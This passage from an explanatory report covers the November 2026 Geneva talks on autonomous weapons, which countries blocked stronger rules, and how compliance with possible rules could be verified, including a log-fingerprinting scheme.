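Rules for ordinary autonomous weapons have been much harder to agree on. Governments have discussed them for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. Before a conference in Geneva in November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting treaty negotiations. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), relaying the Guardian, reports that an overwhelming majority of those present wanted a mandate to negotiate binding rules.

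The convention works by consensus, so any one country can block a decision. After an all-night session on 21 November, the conference agreed only "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument on autonomous weapons by 2028. The instrument may or may not be legally binding. The UN's disarmament chief called this a significant achievement but acknowledged that it could also be seen as falling short, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

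The Guardian blames Russian objections for the failure to get more. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) attributes the weaker text to opposition from the United States, Russia and Israel. Activists quoted by ABC News accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language. Both countries have argued over the years that the existing law of war already covers these weapons. Advocates of a treaty reply that the two governments want to be free to develop them.

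Both explanations can be true. Existing law forbids attacks on civilians with any weapon, but it does not specify how long a drone may search without contact, what its commander must know about the software or what record it must leave. The Pentagon already has rules on all three, so a treaty with similar rules would constrain the United States less than its opposition suggests, though it would make those rules harder to waive.

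### Verification

The most serious objection to any treaty is that nobody could tell who was obeying it. Inspectors can count missile silos from satellite photographs, but a drone that waits for an operator's approval may look exactly like one that doesn't. As Anduril's Altius showed, the only difference may be the orders it is given. A government could also show inspectors a weapon that really does need approval, then load different software the following night.

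Some rules would be easier to check than others:

| Possible rule | What inspectors would need | How a government could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Every attack drone must have a link to an operator | A drone, or the wreck of one | Fit the link and launch without using it |
| A person must approve each target | Orders, and a log of every attack | Change the orders or falsify the log |
| Relevant people must be able to explain the system | Training data, design documents and test results | Hide the documents, or replace the software after the inspection |

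The first rule is crude, but outsiders can sometimes check it. Ukrainians examined the wrecks of V2U drones and found no means of control. A rule on explanation would be the hardest of the three to verify, because a government would have to show a rival documents describing what its network was trained on, which would also reveal how to fool it. The Pentagon does not publish such documents even for Americans.

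Secret logs could still serve as evidence. On the day of an attack, the government that owns the weapon could give an international body a short digital fingerprint of the log, which reveals nothing about the contents. If the attack is later found to have killed civilians, the government can open the log, and inspectors can compute the fingerprint again to confirm that nobody has altered the file since. This would not detect a log that was false from the start or an attack that a government never reported, and it would work badly for a drone that keeps no log and destroys itself. But a government that had kept honest records could prove that an attack was a mistake without publishing details of its other attacks.
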